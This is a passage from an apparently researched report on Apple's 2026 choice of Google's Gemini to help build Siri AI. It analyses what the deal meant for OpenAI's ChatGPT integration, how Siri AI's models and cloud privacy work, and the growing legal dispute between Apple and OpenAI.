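The same *Financial Times* report quoted a person close to OpenAI, who said that in autumn 2025 the company had made "a conscious decision to not become the custom model provider for Apple". It wanted to concentrate on the AI device it was developing with Jony Ive, Apple's former head of design. OpenAI declined to comment.

If OpenAI competed and lost, it missed out on perhaps $1 billion a year, and Apple's preference for Google is some evidence against OpenAI's model, price or reliability as a partner. If OpenAI declined the work, it gave up that money deliberately, and Apple's choice is little evidence of how the two companies' models compare. Calling the result a setback for OpenAI would then require showing that declining was a mistake.

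9to5Mac noted that Apple may never have offered OpenAI a contract. OpenAI could have decided only that it would refuse if asked, and a person close to the company could still truthfully call that a conscious decision.

Apple was still testing OpenAI's models in early September, and by 5 November it was finalising terms with Google. "Autumn" covers that whole period, so OpenAI might have withdrawn while it had a real chance, or after it could see that Google was winning.

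A second version appeared in May 2026, when OpenAI was considering legal action against Apple. According to Bloomberg's article, as reprinted by The Wealth Advisor, Apple had weighed a broader arrangement with OpenAI before it chose Google, but OpenAI "wasn't interested" because it felt burned by the ChatGPT integration. An unnamed OpenAI executive said, "Apple has so much market power that they can dictate terms." Daring Fireball (2026) remarked that this would be easier to believe if OpenAI had said it before Apple and Google announced their partnership. The same objection applies to the January version, which came out within three days of the announcement.

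There are still reasons to take the claim seriously. OpenAI had bought Ive's device company, io, for $6.5 billion, so its hardware plans were real. Supplying a model behind the scenes would have improved the iPhone just as OpenAI was trying to build an alternative to it. OpenAI had also been lowering its expectations of Apple since January 2025. Its device plans and its bad experience with Siri are different explanations, but they are reasonably compatible.

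The device may equally have put Apple off. Munster suggested that it had made Apple less interested in a deeper partnership, and The Decoder suggested that Apple might have seen it as a threat while regarding Google's Pixel phones as a minor one. Apple and OpenAI could each have lost interest in the other without either making or refusing an offer. It is plausible that OpenAI lost interest, but it remains unproven that it turned down a contract.

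### Who pays whom

Liedtke (2026) reported in *‘Apple Intelligence,’ powered by Gemini, marks a ‘major validation moment for Google’* that Google pays Apple more than $20 billion a year for its place in search. Apple reportedly pays Google about $1 billion a year for Gemini. Neither Apple nor OpenAI paid the other a fee for ChatGPT in Siri, but Apple took a share of any subscriptions.

Google's search payments to Apple are therefore about 20 times the reported annual cost of Gemini. Gruber described the deal as a 5% reduction in what Apple collects from Google. Pixel Envy's *Google Gemini to Provide Foundation for Some Apple Intelligence Features* observed that even Munster's figure of $5 billion for the entire contract equals only a few months of search payments.

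In search, Google needs Apple to give it the first chance to answer what an iPhone owner types into Safari. In the Gemini deal, Apple was the one that needed help, because it had advertised a product it couldn't finish. Google would also have no advertising to sell beside Siri's answers, so Apple had to pay. It didn't have to pay much, because it could choose among three vendors with models of similar quality. DeepLearning.AI attributed the low price to Apple's skill in making the vendors compete.

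Google also needed the money less than the others did. It had just taken in more than $100 billion in one quarter, and Gruber wondered why it had agreed to such a small fee. He suggested that Google may have seen an advantage in keeping OpenAI and Anthropic away from Apple. Anthropic, which had no search business with Apple to protect, reportedly asked for a much higher fee.

The ChatGPT deal carried no fee, reflecting a more even exchange in 2024, when Apple needed a stopgap and OpenAI wanted access to iPhone owners. By late 2025 each company needed the other less. Apple had found a supplier for Siri itself, and OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users, few of whom seem to have come through Siri.

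These comparisons treat the two Google deals as separate, but they may have been linked. Gurman's sources connected the choice of Google to the search relationship, but nobody has reported whether Google offered Gemini at a discount to protect its place in Safari. If it did, the $1 billion understates what the model was worth, and OpenAI and Anthropic were bidding against a company that could recover the discount through search.

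## January 2026: why the deal was called a setback for OpenAI

Apple and Google didn't mention OpenAI in their joint statement, but within two days much of the coverage was about what OpenAI had lost. Kahn and Nolan (2026), in *Google wins big in AI deal with Apple*, an analysis for Fortune on 13 January, judged the deal good for Google and middling for Apple but "bad news for OpenAI". The same day, Gil Luria of the investment bank DA Davidson told Yahoo Finance that it was "a huge loss for OpenAI", and Andrew Freedman of Hedgeye Risk Management called it a "blow". (The blog post Climateer Investing's *Google's Apple AI deal marks 'huge loss' for OpenAI* (2026) excerpts the article.)

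The first reports, on 12 January, were plainer. CNBC, which received the joint statement before Google posted it, reported a multi-year partnership. Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) led with Google's confirmation and repeated Bloomberg's earlier report that the price was about $1 billion a year. Android Authority's *Apple confirms* (2026) said it wasn't clear what the deal meant for Apple's relationship with OpenAI. Reuters' *Apple, Google strike Gemini deal for revamped Siri in major win* (2026) went further and quoted Parth Talsania, head of Equisights Research, who said Apple's decision "shifts OpenAI into a more supporting role".

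Elon Musk, whose AI company competes with both Google and OpenAI, complained on X about "an unreasonable concentration of power for Google". He didn't mention OpenAI, which he was suing at the time.

### "Replacing ChatGPT"

Some of the coverage confused the choice of Gemini with the removal of ChatGPT. Kanchwala (2026), in *Apple-Google AI Dominance*, wrote that Gemini was "replacing ChatGPT", which would now be "redundant", but later wrote that the OpenAI deal "persists for niche queries". Gairola (2026), in *Gene Munster Says Apple's Move From OpenAI's ChatGPT To Google Gemini*, described a "switch" from ChatGPT to Gemini. Munster had already made the same mistake in his own post on X, where he wrote of "the shift away from GPT".

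Gemini would replace Apple's own models, not ChatGPT, which would continue to answer the questions Siri passed to it.

Even careful writers made mistakes. Kahn and Nolan wrote that Apple had been "dependent on ChatGPT to power Siri". Cunningham's (2026) headline, *Apple chooses Google’s Gemini over OpenAI’s ChatGPT to power next-gen Siri*, was a fair description of the contest, because Apple had tested OpenAI's models for the job. But it named the chatbot, so a reader who knew that ChatGPT was already in Siri could easily conclude that Apple had removed it.

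Talsania said that ChatGPT would remain available for "complex, opt-in queries" and would not be the "default intelligence layer". This was more accurate than most remarks but had a similar problem, because it was already true before the deal. The Indian magazine Open wrote that OpenAI had gone from "strategic partner to optional add-on", but ChatGPT had been optional since it was added to Siri. *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* treated the two roles separately, saying that Apple would continue to offer ChatGPT but that OpenAI's technology would not be at the heart of Apple's AI features.

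### What Apple and OpenAI said

Apple said there were no major changes to the ChatGPT integration at the time, according to Reuters, and gave the technology news site The Information a similar assurance. Apple did not rule out minor changes and made no promise about later years.

The Decoder found the assurance hard to believe if Google's contract was worth several billion dollars. According to Oninvest writer Osipov's summary of the *Financial Times*'s reporting, Munster also expected the integration to languish because two large language models in Apple's products made little sense given the economies of scale. That argument is good for models that Apple pays to run, but weaker for ChatGPT, because OpenAI ran it on its own servers at its own expense and Apple would have saved little by removing it. Apple was more likely to neglect ChatGPT than to remove it. It could keep its word by leaving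 ChatGPT in place while making Siri good enough that few people would want ChatGPT.

OpenAI didn't respond to Reuters and declined to comment to the *Financial Times*. The claim that OpenAI had chosen not to supply Apple came from an unnamed person close to the company. Reporters had no newer comment from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, than his remark to a group of journalists in December that Apple was OpenAI's main long-term rival. Kahn and Nolan used the remark to explain why the deal would hurt OpenAI. It could just as well explain why OpenAI might not have wanted to improve Siri.

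### Alphabet passes $4 trillion

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reached a market value of $4 trillion for the first time on the day of the announcement. Kahn and Nolan wrote that the deal had lifted it to that value. Semafor's *Alphabet joins $4 trillion club* (2026) reported that the company hit the mark "after Apple picked Google's Gemini", and Reuters said the news "helped power" the rise.

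"Helped" is about right, because Alphabet was already close enough to $4 trillion to pass it on almost any good day. Its main class of shares rose by at most 1.7% that day, to a record $334.04, according to a separate Reuters report carried by Pakistan Today, *Alphabet hits $4 trillion valuation as AI refocus lifts sentiment* (2026). At a value of $4 trillion, a 1.7% rise is worth about $67 billion, so Alphabet must have started the day at $3.93 trillion or more. It slipped back below $4 trillion later in the session, as Liedtke reported, then rose another 1.2% on Tuesday.

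Most of Alphabet's climb came before the Apple deal was announced. Its shares gained about 65% in 2025, and it overtook Apple in value on the Wednesday before the announcement, according to Reuters' *Alphabet hits $4 trillion valuation, surpasses Apple* (2026). Liedtke put the increase in Alphabet's value since September's search ruling at $1.4 trillion. Even if the Apple deal accounted for all of Monday's peak gain, that gain would be about a twentieth of the increase.

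The one-day figure could also be too low, because Bloomberg had described the deal in November, giving investors two months to act on the report. Nobody can say how much of the November and December gains came from the Apple deal and how much from Gemini 3, which Google released in the same period.

The $67 billion gain was 67 times the reported annual payment, too large to be explained by the fee. If investors were reacting to the deal, they were responding to what it suggested about Google's future. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares, so the stock market gave no direct verdict on it.

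### Apple's choice as a judgement on the models

Kahn and Nolan wrote that Apple's phrase "most capable foundation" was the "ultimate validation" of Gemini. They thought Apple's decision to use Gemini strengthened a widespread view that Google had caught up with OpenAI and now edged past it.

There was decent evidence for that view apart from Apple's deal. Gemini 3 had beaten rival models on standard industry tests, and Altman had declared a "code red" inside OpenAI in response. OpenAI then rushed out GPT-5.2, and reviewers disagreed about how it compared with Gemini 3, according to the Yahoo Finance article. In January it was reasonable to think that Google had caught up, but hard to be confident that it was ahead.

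Apple's choice should be some evidence of the models' quality, because Apple had spent months testing them on work it wanted done. But Apple was already finalising terms with Google on 5 November, before Gemini 3 was out and about a month before GPT-5.2. Unless the vendors gave Apple early versions, it can't have compared those two models, which were the ones being debated in January. Reports of the tests also conflict. Gurman reported that Anthropic ranked ahead of Google and didn't say where OpenAI placed, while Open wrote that Gemini had reportedly performed better under sustained testing. Both could be true if, as Kanchwala wrote, Anthropic's model led only at first. Kanchwala also wrote that OpenAI "fell short" in the tests and that Apple found the "colder" tone of GPT-5 unacceptable, but cited no source for either claim.

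Apple also had reasons to prefer Google besides the quality of Gemini's answers. TidBITS's *Apple Turns to Google's Gemini to Power Siri and Apple Intelligence* (2026) noted that Google was profitable and had worked with Apple for years, while OpenAI and Anthropic were still burning through investors' money. Financial stability and a working relationship matter a good deal to a company choosing a supplier for several years. Hamza Mudassir, who teaches strategy at Cambridge's business school, suggested to Kahn and Nolan that Google's ownership of its own cloud might have let it offer guarantees on privacy and intellectual property that its rivals couldn't match. He was guessing from outside, but the guess is sensible because the agreement covers cloud technology as well as models.

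Apple's choice is weak evidence that Google's models were better than OpenAI's, but it may still have hurt OpenAI's reputation. A business choosing an AI company could easily take Apple's decision as a recommendation, without asking what Apple paid or which model versions it tested.

### ChatGPT's growth

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in January 2026, but recent reports suggested its usage growth was slowing. Kahn and Nolan thought OpenAI might find it harder to add users now that it was "deprived of built-in distribution through Apple's customer base", which they put at about 1.5 billion iPhone users.

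ChatGPT was staying in Siri, so OpenAI kept that distribution, which had not been worth much. A source told The Information that the partnership had brought OpenAI almost no additional traffic, The Decoder reported. An anonymous source speaking that week might have wanted to make the loss look small, but the claim fits with OpenAI's decision a year earlier to lower its forecast for the integration. If Siri had sent ChatGPT hardly any users, losing the whole integration would barely have slowed ChatGPT's growth.

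Freedman had a better version of the argument, which was that Gemini's spread as a general-purpose model would make it "harder for OpenAI to continue to take share". Google already supplied much of Samsung's phone AI and owned Android, the operating system on most phones that aren't iPhones, while OpenAI had no phone operating system of its own. Adding Apple would put Google's models on the vast majority of the world's smartphones, as Yahoo Finance noted.

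But having its models on iPhones would not, by itself, give Google any users there. In the Verge article *What Apple and Google's Gemini deal means for both companies* (Field, 2026), Blake Reid, a law professor at the University of Colorado, contrasted the deal with search. Apple sends Google a huge volume of search queries, which makes it harder for anyone else to build a competing search engine. Apple's wording suggested that it would customise Google's technology and run it as an Apple service. If so, Google would get money from Apple but not the users' questions that could help it pull further ahead of OpenAI.

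The more serious threat to ChatGPT was a better Siri. People who had been opening the ChatGPT app because Siri was inadequate might stop doing so. If a quarter of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users had iPhones and one in ten of those switched entirely to Siri, OpenAI would lose 20 million weekly users, or 2.5% of its total. Both proportions are invented, and nobody had better ones in January because Apple hadn't yet released the new Siri. Such a loss would be modest, but probably much bigger than anything OpenAI stood to lose from the old integration.

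A new Siri would have competed with ChatGPT in the same way if Apple had built it on Anthropic's Claude or on working models of its own. Even a Siri built on OpenAI's models would have drawn people away from the ChatGPT app, though Apple would then have paid OpenAI.

### Whose name iPhone users would see

Altman had noted that many people treat ChatGPT as another word for AI. Kahn and Nolan suggested that this could change if iPhone owners enjoyed using Gemini through Siri and came to see it as the better model. William Kerwin, an analyst at Morningstar, compared the deal with Google's place in Apple's search and told Field he thought Gemini would become "a de facto option as an AI model" for consumers.

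The comparison doesn't hold for branding. A Safari search shows people Google's name, but the joint statement didn't commit Apple to showing the word "Gemini" anywhere. Someone who loved the new Siri but didn't read technology news would have had no reason to credit Google.

Apple's handling of the announcement suggested the same thing. iDrop News' *Will Siri Really Be ‘Powered by Gemini’?* noted that the statement went to CNBC and then to Google's blog, but did not appear in Apple's newsroom. John Gruber of Daring Fireball inferred that Apple meant it for investors and people who follow the industry, not its customers.

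Kerwin may have had a second arrangement in mind. Morningstar expected that users would also be able to choose to share their requests directly with Gemini, as they could with ChatGPT, and Gemini's name would then presumably appear. Kahn and Nolan thought the deal might even lead Apple to install the Gemini app on new iPhones. Either step would have put Google's chatbot in direct competition with ChatGPT for iPhone owners' attention. Neither was in the January statement, and a source told Axios that the deal didn't relate to distribution of the Gemini app (*Apple picks Google to make Siri smarter*, 2026).

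OpenAI already knew that Apple might work with Google. Days after Apple announced the ChatGPT agreement, Fortune (2024) reported that Apple was already discussing Gemini's chatbot as an additional option and should have a deal by the end of that year. In January 2026, ChatGPT was still the only outside chatbot in Siri, so it was the only AI company's product that iPhone owners would see named there.

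### OpenAI's view of Apple's plans

Altman hoped that OpenAI's device with Jony Ive would rival the phone as the main way people use AI assistants. Kahn and Nolan argued that when ChatGPT powered Siri, OpenAI had "a good view" of the capabilities its device would have to compete with, but would now see less of them.

OpenAI probably never had much insight into Apple's plans. From the questions Siri passed to ChatGPT, it could learn what Siri was bad at in 2025, but not what Apple was building for 2026. OpenAI's side later said that Apple had been unwilling to share details even of the ChatGPT integration. Since the integration was continuing, OpenAI would still see whatever it had seen before.

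A company that trained a custom model for Siri would have learned far more, because it would probably have needed to know which tasks Apple wanted the assistant to do, how quickly it had to answer and roughly when Apple planned to release it. Apple would have known that this information was useful to OpenAI. If OpenAI's device plans helped push Apple towards Google, as Munster suggested, OpenAI couldn't have had both this information and a competing device. The disadvantage that Kahn and Nolan identified would then have come from OpenAI's decision to build hardware, which it made months before Apple chose Gemini.

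### The job OpenAI didn't get

Luria told Yahoo Finance that failing to win the Apple contract set OpenAI back "quite a bit". This explanation doesn't depend on any confusion about ChatGPT's role, because a company can be worse off for missing a contract it never held, provided it wanted the contract and the contract was worth having.

Within the week, people disagreed about whether OpenAI had wanted the deal. At Google's reported price, OpenAI would have earned about $1 billion a year, minus the cost of the work. It would have gained no users under its own name and, on Apple's usual terms, no user data to train on. Kahn and Nolan thought the supplier might also get a share of revenue from purchases through Siri, which could have been worth more than the fee, but nobody had reported such a term. Keeping Google out might have been valuable in itself, though OpenAI would have had to help a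 rival device-maker to do it.

OpenAI may not have lost the job for good, since a source told Axios that the deal wasn't exclusive. People on either side of the deal had reason to stress this, because a court had recently restricted Google's exclusive agreements, but TidBITS also described the deal as non-exclusive and suggested that Apple wanted to keep its options open. The right to hire a second supplier may have little practical value, because Apple would have to adapt and test another large model for the same work, and Munster's point about economies of scale applies here too. Dan Ives of the investment firm Wedbush predicted that Google could become Apple's exclusive AI partner, according to Gairola.

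OpenAI's best chance of replacing Google later was to build a model so much better that Apple would accept the trouble of switching. It would also have had to compete with Apple's own models. TidBITS compared the deal to the iPhone's original maps, which used Google's data from 2007 until Apple replaced it with its own in 2012, and expected Apple to try to do the same with AI.

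## June to December 2026: Siri AI and what remained of ChatGPT in it

On 8 June 2026, at its annual developers' conference, Apple showed the Siri it had built with Google's help. The announcement included the features Apple had postponed in March 2025. Apple's examples included finding a hotel confirmation number in an old email and a restaurant that a friend had recommended in a message. Apple released Siri AI with iOS 27 on 14 September, in English only and still labelled a beta.

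Siri AI was also a chatbot, although a year earlier Federighi and Greg Joswiak, Apple's head of marketing, had dismissed the idea of a "bolted-on chatbot" (The Next Web, 2026). Siri had its own app, where people could type questions, ask follow-ups and return to old conversations on any of their Apple devices. It could also look up almost anything on the web. It was the first version of Siri with a real chance of drawing people away from the ChatGPT app.

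### How much of Siri AI is Gemini

That afternoon, Federighi told reporters that Siri AI uses no part of Google Assistant, contains no code from the Gemini app, uses none of the models that Google offers its customers, and doesn't rely on Google Search for facts. For current events, he said, it uses the World Knowledge Service, which Apple built over many years, according to the transcript in 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI*.

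What Apple does use is less clear. Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, told the same reporters that Apple had trained four of its five models on proprietary data and refined them with outputs from Google's most capable Gemini models. In this technique, called distillation, a smaller model trains on a large model's answers to many prompts until it can produce similar ones. The smaller model gains some of the larger one's ability, costs much less to run, and can have a completely different internal design.

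The designs do seem to be Apple's. AFM 3 Core Advanced, the larger of the two on-device models, uses a technique from Apple's researchers. Many large models divide their parameters into groups, called experts, and choose different groups for each word or part of a word they produce. A phone can't fetch the groups from storage that fast, so Apple's model chooses a set for the whole request and changes it only occasionally, as Apple explains in its research post. The main server model, AFM 3 Cloud, builds on a design Apple introduced in 2025. Copying Gemini's parameters into a model with a different layout wouldn't work, so these designs support Subramanya's account.

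Apple writes in the research post that all the models shared "a common initial foundation" before it specialised them, but does not explain where that foundation came from. Jason Cross of Macworld concluded that four of the models are customised versions of Gemini. The fifth, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, would then be essentially Google's standard model, probably with different training data, according to 9to5Mac's *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini*.

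Cross's reading is more convincing for Cloud Pro than for the other models. Subramanya didn't include Cloud Pro among the models refined with Gemini's outputs, and described its quality as "similar to Gemini frontier models". Apple's post also gives no details of Cloud Pro's internal design. Federighi's remark about Google's customers doesn't rule out Cross's reading, because Google could have made a version of Gemini for Apple alone.

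"Powered by Gemini, but not Gemini" is a fair description of most of Siri AI, because the user gets answers from Apple's models, which Google's models helped to train. The hardest requests, however, may be answered by a model closely related to Gemini.

Apple's published tests compare the new models only with its own earlier ones. Its graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud's answers on 64.7% of text prompts and the 2025 server model's on 8.7%, presumably with no preference on the rest. Their satisfaction ratings were about 36% higher for AFM 3 Cloud than for the 2025 model, and about 10% higher for Cloud Pro than for AFM 3 Cloud.

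If both ratings use the same scale and the 2025 model scores 100, AFM 3 Cloud scores 136 and Cloud Pro about 150. Nearly three-quarters of the improvement would come from AFM 3 Cloud, which Apple runs on its own chips. This average may understate Cloud Pro's importance, because Apple uses it for the hardest work. Still, Apple seems to need Google more for training its models than for running them.

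None of these figures shows how Siri AI compares with ChatGPT. The Next Web pointed out that, as of June, no independent benchmark supported the comparison with Gemini either.

### What Google can see

Suppose an iPhone owner asks Siri AI when a singer is coming to town and wants to email the date to a friend. By Federighi's description, a model on the phone first turns the speech into text. The system orchestrator then determines whether the phone can handle the request alone and, if it can't, contacts a model in Private Cloud Compute. Siri AI gets the tour dates from the World Knowledge Service and uses the Mail app's actions to draft the email.

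Google's servers handle a Siri request only if it goes to Cloud Pro, because the other four models run on the device or on servers with Apple's own chips. Apple kept those servers running when it added Google's data centres, a change InfoQ (2026) called "an expansion, not a migration". The companies hadn't disclosed how much capacity Apple had committed to or which of Google's regions it would use, so outsiders couldn't tell what share of Siri's requests Google's data centres handled.

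The owner of a server can normally read what is in its memory, so using Google's machines created a problem that Apple didn't have in its own data centres. Some Intel and Nvidia chips can keep a program's memory encrypted while it runs, a method known as confidential computing. Apple doesn't rely on that alone, because somebody who controls the machine might still work out secrets indirectly, for example from how long operations take. It therefore also checks all the other software on the machine, including the layers beneath its own programs that a cloud company would usually keep private.

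Apple also keeps a permanent record of every Google machine in the system, to make it harder for anyone to add a tampered one unnoticed. For parts that could leak users' data, the software checks depend on hardware from at least two vendors, so compromising one vendor's hardware isn't enough to defeat them.

Google can presumably still see how busy its machines are and how much encrypted traffic reaches them, but if the protections work, it can't see the questions or answers. In *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, Google engineers Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) also described the platform as meeting strict security requirements, but Google is not a neutral judge of it. 9to5Mac thought this was the one part of the system where users had to trust the quality of Apple's work. Apple has promised to publish the software and give security researchers access to live machines, which should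 reduce the need for that trust over time.

Apple also says that it doesn't train its own models on users' private data or their interactions with Siri.

### Reaching ChatGPT in iOS 27

To use ChatGPT in the new Siri app, an iPhone user holds a finger on the text field, taps "Ask…" and chooses ChatGPT, as Mendes showed in *Siri AI app on iOS 27 lets users easily switch*. On a Mac, the user Control-clicks the field instead. The text in the field then changes from "Ask Siri" to "Ask ChatGPT".

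Siri no longer suggests ChatGPT on its own, as MacRumors' *Switch Siri AI for ChatGPT on Your Mac* (2026) confirmed two weeks after the release.

Biswas liked the change because ChatGPT no longer felt like an emergency backup for Siri. It helps people who already prefer ChatGPT, but few others will discover ChatGPT in a menu hidden behind a long press. OpenAI may not have lost much, though, since its side had complained that people had to ask the old Siri for ChatGPT by name.

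For a while, it looked as though Apple might remove some of the friction that OpenAI had blamed for the integration's poor results. In the June test version, Mendes found ChatGPT in the menu even when its extension was off in Settings. By August, Biswas was advising readers who couldn't find ChatGPT to check that the extension was on.

When people choose ChatGPT, neither it nor Siri has access to their conversations with the other. If Siri has just found someone's flight and hotel in their email and they then ask ChatGPT to plan the trip, they have to give it the dates themselves. This separation protects privacy, since details from the user's email could otherwise reach OpenAI without the user deciding to send them. It also makes ChatGPT less useful than Siri for anything that depends on those details.

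Biswas found that the app could switch assistants unexpectedly. Asking ChatGPT "Is it the Siri app?" sent the conversation back to Siri, while telling Siri to switch to ChatGPT opened the separate ChatGPT app. These may have been faults in the test software.

More importantly for OpenAI, Biswas also found that conversations with ChatGPT in the Siri app didn't appear in the user's ChatGPT history, even when the user had signed in. Old conversations give people a reason to return to a chatbot, and to pay for it once they have work stored there. Someone could use ChatGPT through Siri for months without building up any history in OpenAI's own app. Apple may have fixed this since August, but according to MacRumors, users still couldn't make ChatGPT the default assistant at the end of September.

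### Requests that no longer need ChatGPT

Siri AI also took over much of what Apple had added ChatGPT to do. The table compares ChatGPT's earlier functions with what Apple announced in June. The information about adding documents to a conversation comes from MacRumors' guide to the new Siri.

| Request | How ChatGPT used to help | What Siri AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| A difficult general question | Siri could pass it on | Answer from the web and take follow-up questions |
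| A question about a document | Siri could send the file, with permission | Accept the document in the conversation |
| A question about something in view | Visual Intelligence could send the picture | Answer from the camera, and act on what it sees |
| A draft of an email or other text | The Compose option sent a description | Write the draft, and imitate how the user normally writes to that person |
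| A picture | ChatGPT offered extra styles in Image Playground | Create or edit one with Apple's own image model |

Siri AI can use personal information for some of these jobs. If someone usually sends their manager short bullet points, Siri can draft the next email in that style. ChatGPT would need examples from the user to do that. So Siri has an advantage in ordinary messages, even where the two models write equally well.

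ChatGPT keeps the people who prefer its answers, want its paid features or have longer projects. Siri AI also can't do some jobs. In September it still couldn't handle CSV files, a common format for tables of data, according to TechSpot's *A hidden feature suggests Apple might let you replace Siri* (2026).

Apple also limits how much people can use some features that need its more powerful server models. 9to5Mac reported in September that most plans for iCloud+, Apple's paid storage service, come with higher limits. In 2024 OpenAI hoped that Siri's users would buy ChatGPT subscriptions. By late 2026, users who reached Apple's limit could turn to ChatGPT, but they could also buy a subscription from Apple to use Siri more.

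### Extensions and the hidden code

For most of 2026, reports suggested that ChatGPT would soon have company in Siri. Bloomberg's *Apple to Open Siri to Rival AI Assistants in Strategy Shift* (2026), published on 26 March and based on unnamed sources, said that iOS 27 would let competing services do what ChatGPT already did. The system is called Extensions. (Confusingly, Apple's settings already use the word "extension" for ChatGPT.)

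Under the reported plan, users would install an app such as Claude or Gemini and select it in the Apple Intelligence and Siri settings. Siri could then send it questions, according to MacRumors' *Apple Plans to Let Rival AI Chatbots Integrate With Siri* (2026). Three days before the June conference, MacRumors' *iOS 27 Will Let You Pick Claude or Gemini Instead of ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the choice would also apply to Writing Tools and Image Playground. Any AI company could take part by adding support for Extensions to its app.

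Apple then presented iOS 27 without mentioning a framework for third-party AI models in Siri. Pritchard (2026) called it a very important missing feature in *WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance*. Within a week, Gurman reported that Apple had built the framework, according to iClarified's *Apple Has Built a Framework for Third-Party AI Models in Siri* (2026).

In September, the developer "pdfu" found the two hidden mechanisms for outside models in Apple's code. Using the first, pdfu got Claude working as an extension on a Mac, next to ChatGPT in the menu. When pdfu asked Claude to create a reminder, Claude interpreted the request, but Siri carried it out because it required access to one of Apple's own apps. TechSpot reported that Claude did create a CSV file by itself. The demonstration is good evidence that Extensions exists and at least partly works. It also suggests that Apple intends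 to control what outside chatbots can do on the device.

The second mechanism, for replacing Siri AI's server model, could matter much more to OpenAI. Another company's model would work out the answer or the steps of a task, and Siri would present the answer or carry out the task. The user would still be talking to Siri. Google got a similar role in January. pdfu identified OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as one of the possible models, but Apple hadn't confirmed any such arrangement.

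AppleInsider's *Siri AI is built to be replaceable by Claude or ChatGPT* (2026) took the code as a sign that users would be able to switch models themselves. That is possible, but Apple could have built the mechanism for its own use, for example to help its engineers compare suppliers or to strengthen its position when the agreement with Google comes up for renewal. A model's name in the code could also be left over from a test. The code is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI will get a second chance to supply Siri's model.

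Apple listed neither mechanism among its announcements from September to mid-November. As far as the public record shows, Siri app users in December 2026 can still choose only between Siri and ChatGPT, so the delay modestly benefits OpenAI.

If Apple does release Extensions, Google's technology could power Siri while its Gemini chatbot also appears beside ChatGPT in the menu. ChatGPT would then have to compete with Gemini for the small group of people who open that menu.

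### Where Siri AI is available

On 26 October, Apple announced that Siri AI was available in more languages. Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish* reported that Apple planned to add those five languages that month.

Siri AI needs an iPhone 15 Pro or Pro Max, or any model from the iPhone 16 onwards. Thurrott's *Apple Reveals New Siri AI and Other Software Updates* (2026) noted that iOS 27 runs on phones as old as the iPhone 11 from 2019. Many people therefore have the new software without the new Siri. Some who do have Siri AI get a lesser version, because the more expressive voices and better dictation need Apple's most powerful on-device model. In June, the only iPhones Apple listed as able to run that model were the iPhone Air, 17 Pro and 17 Pro Max.

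iPhones and iPads in the European Union don't have Siri AI at all. Apple attributed this to the EU's Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest technology companies to open parts of their products to competitors, in a notice headed "Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU". Its announcements up to mid-November included nothing about an end to the delay, so the restriction appears to remain in December. Europeans can use Siri AI on a Mac or a Vision Pro headset.

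It is unclear whether the Apple Watch would get Siri AI in the EU. Apple's June press release listed it among the devices that would. But the Watch needs a nearby iPhone that can run the feature, and TechCabal's *All Apple Intelligence features you should expect in iOS 27* reported that EU owners would miss out for that reason.

Siri AI was also unavailable in China at launch. Apple said it was working through regulatory requirements there. OpenAI's app therefore doesn't yet compete with the new Siri on iPhones in two very large markets, though this doesn't help OpenAI in China, where it doesn't offer ChatGPT.

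### How good reviewers found it

Federico Viticci, an experienced reviewer, had used the test version for a month when it opened to the public in July. In *Siri AI and Apple's Trickle-Up Strategy*, Viticci (2026) called it a much better Siri, expected it to be a huge success, and considered its chatbot abilities a serious threat to OpenAI. This was one reviewer's prediction, made before most people could try the product.

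Engadget's *iOS 27 preview* was less enthusiastic, calling Siri AI "practical but plain". The reviewer mainly used Gmail, but Siri could find messages about deliveries only in Apple's Mail app. Siri can search other companies' apps once their developers connect them to Spotlight, Apple's search system. The information it can find about a user therefore depends partly on outside companies, including Google, which makes Gmail.

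In September, PhoneArena found that Siri AI was still not as good as Google's Gemini assistant, and complained of a bug that cut people off mid-request. This is consistent with Subramanya's claim about Cloud Pro, because a good model can't make up for an assistant that interrupts its users. But it suggests that licensing Google's technology hadn't been enough for Apple to match Google's product.

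PhoneArena also argued that Siri AI's great strength was reaching well over a billion iPhones by default, while Google and OpenAI had to persuade people to download their apps. That number is too high, since older iPhones can't run Siri AI and those in the EU and China don't have it. But the basic point holds, because people with a suitable phone don't need to look for another chatbot. None of these reviews can show how many ChatGPT users have switched, and the survey PhoneArena cited covered the old Siri.

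John Ternus, who succeeded Cook as chief executive on 1 September, has argued that Siri doesn't need to win the race for intelligence and that its biggest advantage lies elsewhere. Tom's Guide reported this in October, based on an interview with Ternus, under the headline *Apple says Siri doesn't need to beat ChatGPT*. The comparison with ChatGPT is the headline's wording.

The argument is convenient for a company that needed Google's help to build its models. It also fits the product Apple released, which is most distinctive when it uses the owner's messages, files and apps. A Siri that is only good enough could still take quick questions and everyday drafts away from ChatGPT, but people who pay OpenAI for harder work would have less reason to leave.

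## May to November 2026: Apple and OpenAI go from partners to opponents in court

On 14 May 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's lawyers were working with an outside law firm on possible action against Apple over the ChatGPT integration. One option was to send Apple a letter accusing it of breach of contract, without filing a lawsuit. A person familiar with OpenAI's decision-making gave the same account to the New York Times, which published it as *OpenAI considers legal action against Apple in strained relationship* (2026).

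Eight weeks later, Apple sued OpenAI. Its suit was about the devices OpenAI was building, and had nothing to do with ChatGPT in Siri.

### The threat over ChatGPT in Siri

OpenAI's executives were unhappy with ChatGPT's limited role in Siri and Apple's other apps. They also thought Apple had advertised the feature too little for many customers to know about it, according to MacRumors, and their attempts to renegotiate had stalled. They weren't objecting to Apple's plan to let other chatbots into Siri.

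Their complaint that people had to ask Siri for ChatGPT by name wasn't always true. In *OpenAI may take legal action against Apple over Siri’s ChatGPT integration*, Nusca (2026) described asking Siri whether OpenAI had ever sued Apple, and Siri passed the question to ChatGPT without being asked to. This is only one example, so it doesn't show how often this happened.

Neither company has published the contract or said which state's law governs it. Both are based in California, and if that state's law applies, OpenAI would have to show that it kept its side of the agreement, that Apple failed to do something the agreement required, and that this failure cost OpenAI money.

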